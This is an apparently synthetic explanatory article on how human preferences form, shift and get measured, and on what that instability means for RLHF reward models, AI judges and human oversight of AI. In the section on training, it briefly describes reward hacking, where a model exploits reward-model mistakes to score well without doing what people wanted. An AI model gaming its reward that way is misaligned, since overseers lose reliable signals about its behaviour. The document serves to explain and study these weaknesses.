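# How human preferences form and vary with context, and what this means for AI oversight

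## What is a preference, and where does AI oversight rely on human ones?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. People show their preferences in what they choose, the scores they give and what they say they like. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) collect preferences to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They pay people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers those people picked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Oversight more broadly, meaning the judging, checking and correcting of AI systems in training and in use, also relies on human judgement. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have spent decades finding cases where a person's judgement does not reflect a fixed preference, but most oversight practice assumes that it does.

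*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the method with a simple example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replies only "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

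It is hard to say what that click records. The rater may have known that Ramaphosa held the office, or she may not have known and trusted the answer that sounded more careful. She may just like full sentences. Another rater might have found the advice about sources tiresome but picked the same answer because the name was right. Each of these choices produces the same entry in the data, consisting of a question, a winning answer and a losing one. Hidden context is anything that affected the choice but isn't recorded with it, such as the wording of the instructions or the rater's mood. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask the general question, "What do human feedback signals actually measure?", in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal addressed to their fellow cognitive scientists.

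### Choices, ratings, values and facts

A rater is a person who compares or scores AI outputs. When a rater chooses between two answers, the choice shows which one she preferred, but not by how much. Ratings, such as 70 and 40 out of 100, also show how strongly she preferred it, provided she uses the scale consistently. Choices and ratings are both revealed preferences. If she tells an interviewer that accuracy matters more to her than tone, that is a stated preference. She can say this sincerely and still pick the friendlier, less accurate answer ten minutes later. Values, such as honesty and fairness, are broader than preferences because they are standards by which a person judges many options. A single choice rarely reveals which value lay behind it.

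Unlike "Which answer do you like?", a factual question such as "Is this code unsafe?" has an answer that does not depend on the rater, so if two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. Both kinds of question can appear on the same screen with the same pair of buttons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, concentrates on outputs whose quality someone could in principle establish, even if the rater cannot. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. When these judges prefer one program to another, they are guessing at a fact about the code.

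People are more reliable judges of their own values. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls humans "definitionally accurate" about them. In a reply to a critic, though, its writers distinguish this from "empirical accuracy", which depends on such things as time pressure, expertise and incentives. The distinction matters for oversight because a person who clicks in a hurry may misreport her values, even if nobody else can overrule her on what they are.

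Real rating tasks tend to mix facts and tastes. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. According to an instruction guide, replies should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Accuracy is a matter of fact and warmth a matter of taste, but the contractor's guess at what the user wanted affects how they judge both. The score alone does not show which of these lowered it, although the written critique may.

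### What choice theory assumes

The standard economic theory of choice makes several assumptions about people's preferences. Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them, so a rater given two poems about grief can always rank them or call them equal. Transitivity means that a rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Invariance means that a preference stays the same when only the wording or the method of asking changes, so a rater who keeps A when asked which of two answers to keep should discard B when asked which to discard. The theory usually also assumes stability, which means that a rater who picks A on Monday will pick it again on Friday if she has learned nothing new. Textbooks state completeness and transitivity as axioms and mostly take invariance and stability for granted.

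If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, an economist can give every option a number, usually called its utility, such that a higher number always means a more preferred option. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. An AI developer who wants a single score for every possible answer wants much the same thing.

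People break all of these assumptions at times, invariance most famously. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine what that means for AI training. They argue that training relies on a similar chain of assumptions: each rater has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling the judgments of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions hold well enough when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views persist, and the interface does not distort them. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions, and the South African president example seems to be one of them.

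Harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support are harder to judge. A rater may give a constructed preference, which she forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. She may also give a non-attitude, an answer that reflects no actual opinion. Or she may hold a firm view about something other than what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Asking a rater again will not expose this last problem, because her answers can be consistent.

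### From clicks to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Liu and colleagues describe the rest of the process roughly as follows.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters pick the answer they prefer. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy.
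3. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. It is often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number.
4. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before this stage. Without the penalty, the model can learn to give answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, so the raters' choices matter just as much. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this method a standard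 alternative for models with downloadable weights.

To get from choices to scores, developers have usually relied on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers. The probability that a rater picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters instead pick A 90% of the time, then 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) must equal 1/0.9, so exp(−(r_A − r_B)) is 1/9 and the gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training adjusts the scores to make all the raters' choices in the dataset, taken together, as probable as possible.

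Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, because adding the same amount to both changes no probability. Scores of 2.2 and 0 fit the data as well as 102.2 and 100. A high score therefore places an answer above its rivals without establishing that it is good. If both answers in a pair are harmful, the rater picks the less harmful one, and the click doesn't record that both are unacceptable.

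The formula also implies a fairly strong form of transitivity. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the two gaps add up to about 4.4, and the model predicts that they will prefer A to C nearly 99% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. The formula also doesn't distinguish between different sources of the 90%, which affects what a reward model learns. If nine raters in ten always choose A and the tenth always chooses B, the gap is the same as if all ten each choose A nine times in ten.

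### How much training still uses human ratings

AI oversight relies less directly on human preferences than the name RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) might suggest. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run it through tests, and developers use the result as the reward. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models built on preferences as applicable almost anywhere but potentially opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes a machine can check. Even with automatic checking, someone has to decide whether qualities such as brevity or style should count. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)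 points out that knowing an answer is correct does not settle what to reward or by how much.

No industry-wide figure for the mix seems to exist. The chip maker Nvidia has published some of the more detailed recipes, for its Nemotron models. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards across 21 training environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. Next came a software engineering stage, where tests determined the reward, and then an RLHF stage to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. The scores in the RLHF stage came from an AI judge that Nvidia had trained on human preference data and also used in the main stage.

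This judge is a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, whereas older reward models output only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) favors this type over Bradley–Terry reward models, citing evidence that it handles new material better and lowers the risk of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted. The judge is still trained to match human rankings and helpfulness scores. It then makes far more comparisons than the raters did. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it compares every pair of answers that the model generates for a prompt. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia also used such a judge to select the best of several candidate replies as chat examples for the new model to imitate. In these recipes, a fairly small set of human choices has a wide influence on training, as would any quirk in those choices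 that the judge picked up.

One company's recipes don't represent the whole industry, and other companies still hire many raters. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports, from an internal document, that some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Anthropic has confirmed that it also uses human review. Some of the OpenAI contractors had handed the work to an AI. Another contractor, who has rated answers for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output. This is one anonymous account and doesn't show how common the habit is, but it suggests that a click may not record a preference at all.

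### The rest of oversight, and its weak points

AI oversight relies on human judgement in many places besides training reward models. People compare finished models side by side, and public rankings depend on their votes. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and someone has to decide whether the result counts as harmful. Constitutional AI replaces many human comparisons with written principles, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. This saves labour, but the model's behaviour then depends on the quality of the principles, which people still have to choose.

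People have a harder job in audits and in the review of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. AISI expects automated filters to screen an agent's work first and a human to confirm any costly response. The human may not know the code under review, and it is difficult to stay alert for a rare harmful case when nearly everything is harmless.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, draw these threads together. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer, and the paper, whose lead author works at AISI, argues that it is largely a problem about humans, because their judgements are critical at every stage from curating data to overseeing agents at work. It names five weaknesses in human supervision:

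- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and that people dispute
- limited attention and throughput, as with the auditor and the stream of harmless actions
- limited counterfactual reasoning, or trouble working out what would have happened had things gone differently
- expertise-limited verification, as with the judge who cannot tell whether the code will run

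Context-sensitive judgement and contested values bear most directly on how preferences form and vary. Other problems, such as fatigue and an inability to read unfamiliar code, would remain even if a supervisor's preferences never changed. With context-sensitive judgement, the same person may give two answers to one question, and there may be no fact about which is her real view. Values are contested when two people sincerely give different answers. If each rater votes only once, both cases appear in the dataset as a split vote. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to find out which case they have before choosing how to combine the votes. For instance, tailoring a model to each rater makes sense only if the rater has stable preferences.

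## How do people come to prefer what they prefer?

Whether a rater has a stable preference depends partly on how she formed it. Babies are born with a few preferences, such as a liking for sweetness, and people learn most of the rest from repeated exposure, from what happens when they try something, and from the people around them. Choosing a thing also seems to make them like it a little more. Psychologists have measured several of these effects in experiments and found that most are real but modest.

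### Flavour, exposure and association

Some of this learning starts before birth. A fetus can taste and smell by late pregnancy, according to *Do Human Fetuses Form Long-Lasting Chemosensory Memories?* (2026), and it swallows amniotic fluid that carries flavours from its mother's meals. In *Prenatal and postnatal flavor learning by human infants* (2001), Mennella and colleagues randomly assigned 46 pregnant women to three groups. One group drank carrot juice four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy, then water while breastfeeding. Another drank water in pregnancy and carrot juice during the first two months of breastfeeding. The control group drank water in both periods. When the babies were nearly six months old and had never eaten carrots, their mothers fed them plain cereal on one day and carrot-flavoured cereal on another.

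Babies who had been exposed to carrot flavour in the womb or through milk made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain one. Babies in the control group showed no such difference. Mothers who had drunk the juice in pregnancy also thought their babies enjoyed the carrot cereal more, though knowing what they had drunk may have influenced their ratings. The babies did not eat significantly more of it. *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), similarly found that flavours from the mother's diet affected some of the infants' reactions but not others.

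Adults also tend to like things more after encountering them several times, even if nothing pleasant accompanies them. This is called the mere exposure effect. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed students made-up words up to 25 times each, telling them the words were Turkish, and asked them to guess how positive each word's meaning was. The more often they had seen a word, the more positive they thought its meaning was. In 1989, Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments and estimated an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking.

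Repeated exposure doesn't always make people like something more. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves in which liking rose with the first exposures, levelled off and then fell. The British Psychological Society reported on a team that found no exposure effect for faces. The team suspected that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on looks alone, in which case the ratings would hide any change in liking.

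In evaluative conditioning, a person comes to like or dislike something because it repeatedly appears with something pleasant or unpleasant. In a 1958 experiment by Arthur and Carolyn Staats, students saw the names of nationalities on a screen and heard a word after each. For one group, pleasant words such as "gift" followed "Dutch" and unpleasant ones such as "bitter" followed "Swedish". The other group heard the reverse. Each group then rated the nationality paired with pleasant words more favourably, although nobody had told them anything about Dutch or Swedish people.

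Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, pooled 214 such studies. On average, the pairing moved liking by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Bornstein's correlation converts to almost the same figure. The effect was larger among people who had noticed which things went together. It shrank when the thing later appeared on its own, so a preference acquired this way can fade.

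### Learning from reward

Exposure and association ask nothing of people except some attention. In reward learning a person acts, sees the result and adjusts what she expects next time. The standard formula is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value she expects from an option and r is the reward she gets. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each surprise changes V. Suppose she expects a meal at a new café to be worth 5 out of 10, every meal turns out to be worth 9, and α is 0.5.

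1. The first meal beats her expectation by 4, so V rises by 2, to 7.
2. The second beats it by 2, so V rises to 8.
3. The third beats it by 1, so V rises to 8.5.

The steps shrink as her expectation approaches the true value. But if α stays at 0.5, one bad meal worth 3 brings V down to 5.75. A constant learning rate never produces a firm preference, because the latest meal always counts for half. If α instead falls to 1/n on the nth meal, V becomes the plain average of all her meals. After twenty meals worth 9, the same bad meal lowers V only to about 8.7.

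Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested the idea in people in 2006. Volunteers chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which paid out far more often than the other. Some had taken a drug that raises levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and others a drug that blocks it. The first group learned to choose the better symbol more often than the second, and brain scans showed activity that tracked the surprise term, r − V.

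Feedback stops when people stop trying something. If her first meal at the café is terrible, she may never go back, and V stays low however good the cooking usually is. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Such a preference can last for years without being well informed.

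### How choosing changes liking

Economists usually take a choice as evidence of a preference that already existed. Jack Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) suggested that choosing can also change preferences. Participants rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, each worth about $15 to $30. They then chose between two of them and rated everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen article and fall for the rejected one, a pattern psychologists call spreading. One explanation, from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, is that giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

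Researchers repeated the result for fifty years before Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out a statistical problem. Say many people rank one art print two places above another, and their rankings reflect their tastes with some error. Those who then choose the higher-ranked print probably like it more, on average, than those who choose the other one. If everyone ranks the prints again, the gap should widen in the first group and narrow or reverse in the second. The usual calculation counts both changes as the chosen print rising relative to the other, so it shows spreading even if nobody's taste has changed.

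Chen and Risen offered a theorem to this effect. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated and holds only in a special case. Its proof assumes that the average gap between the two prints stays the same from one ranking to the next. But part of the first gap is luck, so the gap tends to shrink, which can cancel the false spreading.

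The experimental evidence doesn't depend on the theorem. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and half chose after it, when their choice could no longer affect the ranking. The chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they picked, and the average gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places. Choosing might explain that difference of about one place, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

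Chen and Risen also reinterpreted an experiment that Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom had published in 2007. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. Those who took A then chose between B and a third sticker, C. They picked B only 37% of the time, as if rejecting it earlier had made them like it less. But suppose each child had slightly preferred some stickers to others all along. Three of the six possible orders put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. In two of those three, C also ranks above B. Children with stable tastes would therefore pick B about a third of the time, close to the observed 37%.

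One way to avoid the objection is to make the first choice blind, so that existing tastes cannot guide it. In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (Egan, Bloom and Santos, 2010), 96 four-year-olds saw three toys that differed only in colour. An experimenter hid two in one stocking and the third in a second stocking. Half the children reached into the first stocking and chose a toy without looking. The others took the toy that the experimenter had moved to the top. Every child then chose between the toy left in the first stocking and the toy in the second. Two thirds of the children who had chosen blindly picked the toy in the second stocking, compared with 35% of those who had not.

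Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, ran a similar experiment with 21 adults. The adults thought the names of holiday destinations were flashing up too quickly to see, but only nonsense symbols appeared. They pressed a button to choose the left or right side and were then told which destination they had chosen. Their ratings of those destinations rose, but only by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Other participants' ratings did not change when a computer openly chose for them.

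Other researchers have since run studies that correct for the problem in various ways. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average effect of d = 0.40. They found no sign that unpublished failures explained the effect. This is strong evidence that choosing changes what people say they like.

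It is less clear how early in life this begins. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (Silver and colleagues, 2020) reports seven experiments with 189 infants. In the basic design, as described in Indiana Public Media's *Why Do You Like That Toy?* (2022), a baby crawled to one of two coloured blocks, and the researchers then offered the rejected block alongside a new toy. The babies tended to take the new toy, but this tendency disappeared when the researchers had picked the first block for them. That comparison alone would not satisfy Chen and Risen, since the babies could see the blocks and might already have preferred the one they chose. However, Silver and colleagues conclude from the full series that existing tastes don't explain the results.

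*Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* suggests that choices begin to shape preferences later, at about age two. In it, 200 children aged 16 to 36 months made a blind choice between two toys. Those over about two later favoured the toy they had chosen and avoided the one they had discarded. The results for the younger children were evidence against any such effect. Perhaps infants can learn from choosing between things they see, but not yet from choosing between things they must imagine.

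Real money may remove the effect in adults. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave participants eight choices between gambles in which one gamble was plainly better. The researchers controlled whether people chose or rejected a target gamble by making it the better or the worse of the two. Participants then chose between each target and a new gamble, with neither option obviously better. Among 586 people, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The gambles had exact odds and prizes, whereas options such as "Greece" or "Thailand" are much less specific. An obvious choice also gives people little reason to revise their view of their own tastes, so this result does not rule out an effect after harder choices about money.

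The evidence that dissonance causes the change in liking is weaker than the evidence that liking changes. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) tested another classic prediction of dissonance theory, that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. Nearly 4,900 people took part in 39 laboratories, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference, although people who argued against their own view did shift more than those who wrote on a neutral topic. Daryl Bem's rival self-perception theory holds that people work out what they like partly by watching what they do, and it fits the blind-choice results about as well as dissonance does.

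### Society, upbringing and inheritance

People also learn what to value from those they live among. In a study published in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

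No society behaved that way. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon came closest, offering 26% on average and hardly ever rejecting an offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and careful sharing of the catch, offered 58%. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a gift creates an obligation, some people rejected offers of more than half. Groups with more market trade and more to gain from working together made higher offers, and these two factors accounted for about two thirds of the variation between groups. Age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation within groups. However, the sample had only fifteen groups, and their ways of life weren't randomly assigned, so these correlations don't establish what caused the differences.

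Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) randomly selected some primary-school children from disadvantaged German families and offered them a mentor, usually a student, who spent an afternoon a week with them for a year. The researchers measured how much the children shared in simple games, how much they trusted others and how considerately their mothers said they behaved. A score combining these measures rose by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation relative to similar children without a mentor, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended.

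The economic conditions people live through can also shape their preferences. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) compared American households surveyed between 1960 and 2007 by the stock returns they had lived through. People who had experienced poor returns, such as those who grew up in the Great Depression, said they were less willing to take financial risks. Households near the top of the range of experienced returns were about ten percentage points more likely to own shares than those near the bottom. Recent returns mattered most, but early ones still had some influence decades later. People who had experienced poor returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, so some of them may have avoided shares because they expected to lose money rather than because they especially disliked risk.

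Genes account for some of the differences in people's preferences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so researchers estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If attitudes to risk correlated at 0.3 in identical twins and 0.2 in fraternal twins, the estimate would be 2 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 20%. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) estimated about 20% for both risk-taking and giving in experiments with Swedish twins. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their preferences. It also counts random error in a one-off test as part of the environment, which lowers the estimate. Heritability describes variation within one population at one time, so it can't explain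 why the Lamalera offer more than the Machiguenga, and it doesn't set a limit on how much a mentor can change someone's preferences.

### Are tastes fixed underneath?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and should look for explanations of differences in behaviour in prices, income, information and skill. If someone listens to more classical music every year, they would say that her desire for musical enjoyment has stayed the same, but practice has made her better at getting it, so each hour of listening yields more. They extended the argument to addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. They worried that "her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour and therefore predicts none.

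Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets, workplaces and schools help shape people's preferences. They do so, he said, by influencing how people understand a situation, which habits are rewarded and whom children learn from. Paying someone for a favour, for example, can weaken her willingness to do it for nothing. Bowles also drew on the sociologist Melvin Kohn's finding that parents whose jobs let them direct their own work tend to value independence in their children. If Bowles is right, an economist who judges a policy by people's existing preferences ignores the policy's effect on those preferences.

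The two positions are hard to tell apart by watching behaviour, because Stigler and Becker can attribute almost any lasting change to a hidden stock of skill and experience. A fair test would change someone's experience without changing prices, information or relevant skills, then check whether her choices differ. The blind-choice experiments come close. A child who reaches blindly into a stocking for a toy learns nothing useful about the toy she leaves behind, but she still tends to avoid it. The mentoring trial found a larger effect but is a less strict test, because mentors may have changed children's beliefs by teaching them that other people can be trusted. Measuring beliefs separately would help, as it does for the Depression generation.

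Germany's division let researchers test this idea on a national scale. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that East Germans, years after reunification, still wanted more from the state than West Germans, after allowing for income. They attributed much of this to life under communism. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann objected in 2020 that the two regions already differed before the war, and that millions of people left the East before the border closed. The comparison supports Bowles only as far as researchers can rule out prewar differences and migration as explanations.

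Stigler and Becker's approach still works well as a research method, because it makes economists look for changed circumstances before they conclude that tastes have changed. The experiments count against it as a claim about people, though they mostly show small effects on minor preferences.

### Where preferences should be firmest

If people learn preferences this way, the preferences they have tested most often should be the firmest. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years has learned from thousands of cups how much she enjoys it, so one bad cup hardly matters. Alós-Ferrer and Granic summarise a related concept from economics called preference discovery, the idea that people do not fully know their own tastes until they have experienced the options. How far preferences keep changing in adulthood is a separate question, because even after many similar experiences, later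 ones can differ.

People's answers are probably least settled on unfamiliar questions. A rater who cooks with a chatbot's help soon finds out whether she likes short recipes or long ones. If a developer asks her which of two answers about a foreign election is more neutral, she probably has no similar experience to draw on, and after she clicks she sees the next pair without learning whether she judged well. She may care a great deal about fairness, having learned that from her family and schooling, but she lacks practice in applying it to this kind of case.

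Her click may also affect her later choices. If choosing something makes people like it a little more, a rater who picks one style of answer more or less at random could come to favour it. She might then pick the same style next month, and a developer who checked only for consistency would see a stable preference without learning that the rating task had helped create it.

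## How much do preferences and values change over time?

If a rater picks the formal answer in January and the friendly one in July, those two choices alone don't show why they differ. She may have misread one of the answers, so that the data don't match what she thinks (measurement error). She may have been tired or unusually cheerful on one occasion (passing fluctuation). Or she may have come to want something different (lasting change).

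Measurement error alone can look like a change in preferences. Suppose a rater's liking for formal answers stays at 60 on a 100-point scale, but measurement error makes each reading either 50 or 70 with equal chance. Half the time, two readings will differ by 20 points, and a developer who compares them will conclude that her taste has shifted.

The same thing happens in groups. Researchers usually measure stability by correlating people's first and second readings. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first reading doesn't help predict the second. Say half the raters have a true score of 40 and half 60, with the same errors as before. The true scores have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 100, and the errors add another 100. The correlation is then 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, although nobody has changed. Researchers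 call the share of the variance that comes from true scores the reliability of the measure. A correlation also doesn't detect a change that everyone makes by the same amount, since it depends only on relative positions.

The timing of the questions helps to separate measurement error, passing moods and lasting change. Measurement error appears even when the questions are minutes apart. A passing mood lowers the correlation between answers given on different days, but an extra year between them does not lower it further. Lasting change usually accumulates, so the correlation keeps falling as the gap grows. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two readings are not enough to distinguish systematic change from random fluctuation. David Heise showed in 1969 that three are enough under some assumptions. Suppose readings one year apart correlate at 0.40 and readings two years apart at 0.32.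 If reliability is constant and people change at a steady rate, their true positions correlate at 0.32/0.40 = 0.8 from one year to the next, and the reliability is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. If the two-year figure were also 0.40, the same calculation would imply that the true positions had not moved.

### Attitudes to risk

Economists and psychologists have measured willingness to take risks more often than most other preferences. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a set of 39 measures. For some, people described their own attitude to risk, and for others they reported how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, mostly for real money. Six months later, 109 of the participants completed all the measures again.

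*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered much longer periods, with gaps of up to 20 years. It pooled 33 long-running surveys that asked about risk-taking, with 579,114 respondents. The table gives average results from both, with 95% intervals.

| Type of measure | Frey and colleagues: correlation after six months | Bagaïni and colleagues: estimated reliability |
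|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.77) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| Tasks such as lotteries | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.63) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |

To separate error from change, Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a formula that can be written as

correlation after t years = R × (1 − c + c × sᵗ)

R is the reliability, c is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. For example, if R = 0.6, c = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and about 0.33 after ten, but it never falls below 0.30, because half of the real differences are permanent. The actual surveys also showed some change and some long-term stability. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age.

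Individual measures varied widely around these averages. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, while reports of ethically risky behaviour had one of only 0.18. The formula attributes most of the instability in the tasks to error or to fluctuations too short for the surveys to track, so the low figures for tasks don't show that people's attitudes to risk change drastically. Frey and colleagues suggest that people describing themselves draw on memories of many real situations, whereas choices in a lottery task depend more on its format and instructions. They also extracted a general score from what the measures had in common. It correlated at 0.85 over six months, but explained little or none of people's behaviour in the tasks. A rater's single click is probably more like a lottery choice than a self-description.

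### Basic values

Values are broader than preferences, so they might last longer. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed questionnaires that measure ten basic values, including security, power and benevolence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave one of these questionnaires to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The average correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. For a single correlation in a sample of that size, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.62 to 0.75 and 0.72 to 0.81, so the results suggest but don't establish that values became more stable.

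Other studies give lower figures. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) cites research on Australian adults in which two-year correlations ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. It seems unlikely that these adults changed more in two years than the younger group did in four, and differences in the questionnaires and samples could explain much of the gap.

Better evidence suggests that some of the change is real. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which conflicting values moved in opposite directions and compatible values moved together, a pattern that careless answers would not produce. Someone who came to care more about power, for instance, would tend to care less about treating everyone equally. *Stability and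 change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* found a similar pattern among 465 students between the ages of 15 and 18.

Most research on adults' values compares people of different ages at one time. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that this method cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a particular generation. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) instead followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. Millennials, the youngest generation in the sample, accounted for most of the change in values. Among adults, conformity stayed much the same, security and self-direction became more important, and power and stimulation became less important.

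### Do people have political opinions at all?

Political scientists have argued for sixty years about whether unstable survey answers come from the question or the person. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. This would happen if 6 of the 20 held firm views and the other 14 answered at random, since about 7 of those 14 would pick the same side again by chance.

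Converse found that people's answers were least stable on the role of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities. He thought most people had never considered this question before the interviewer asked and would not consider it again until the next interview, so their answers reflected no real opinion. He called these answers "non-attitudes". If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have agreed less over four years than over two, but on this question they did not. People were steadier about school desegregation and government job guarantees, which clearly affected groups or concerns they knew, and much steadier in their party loyalty. Converse guessed from voting records that about 9 in 10 members of Congress would stay on the same side of such policy questions.

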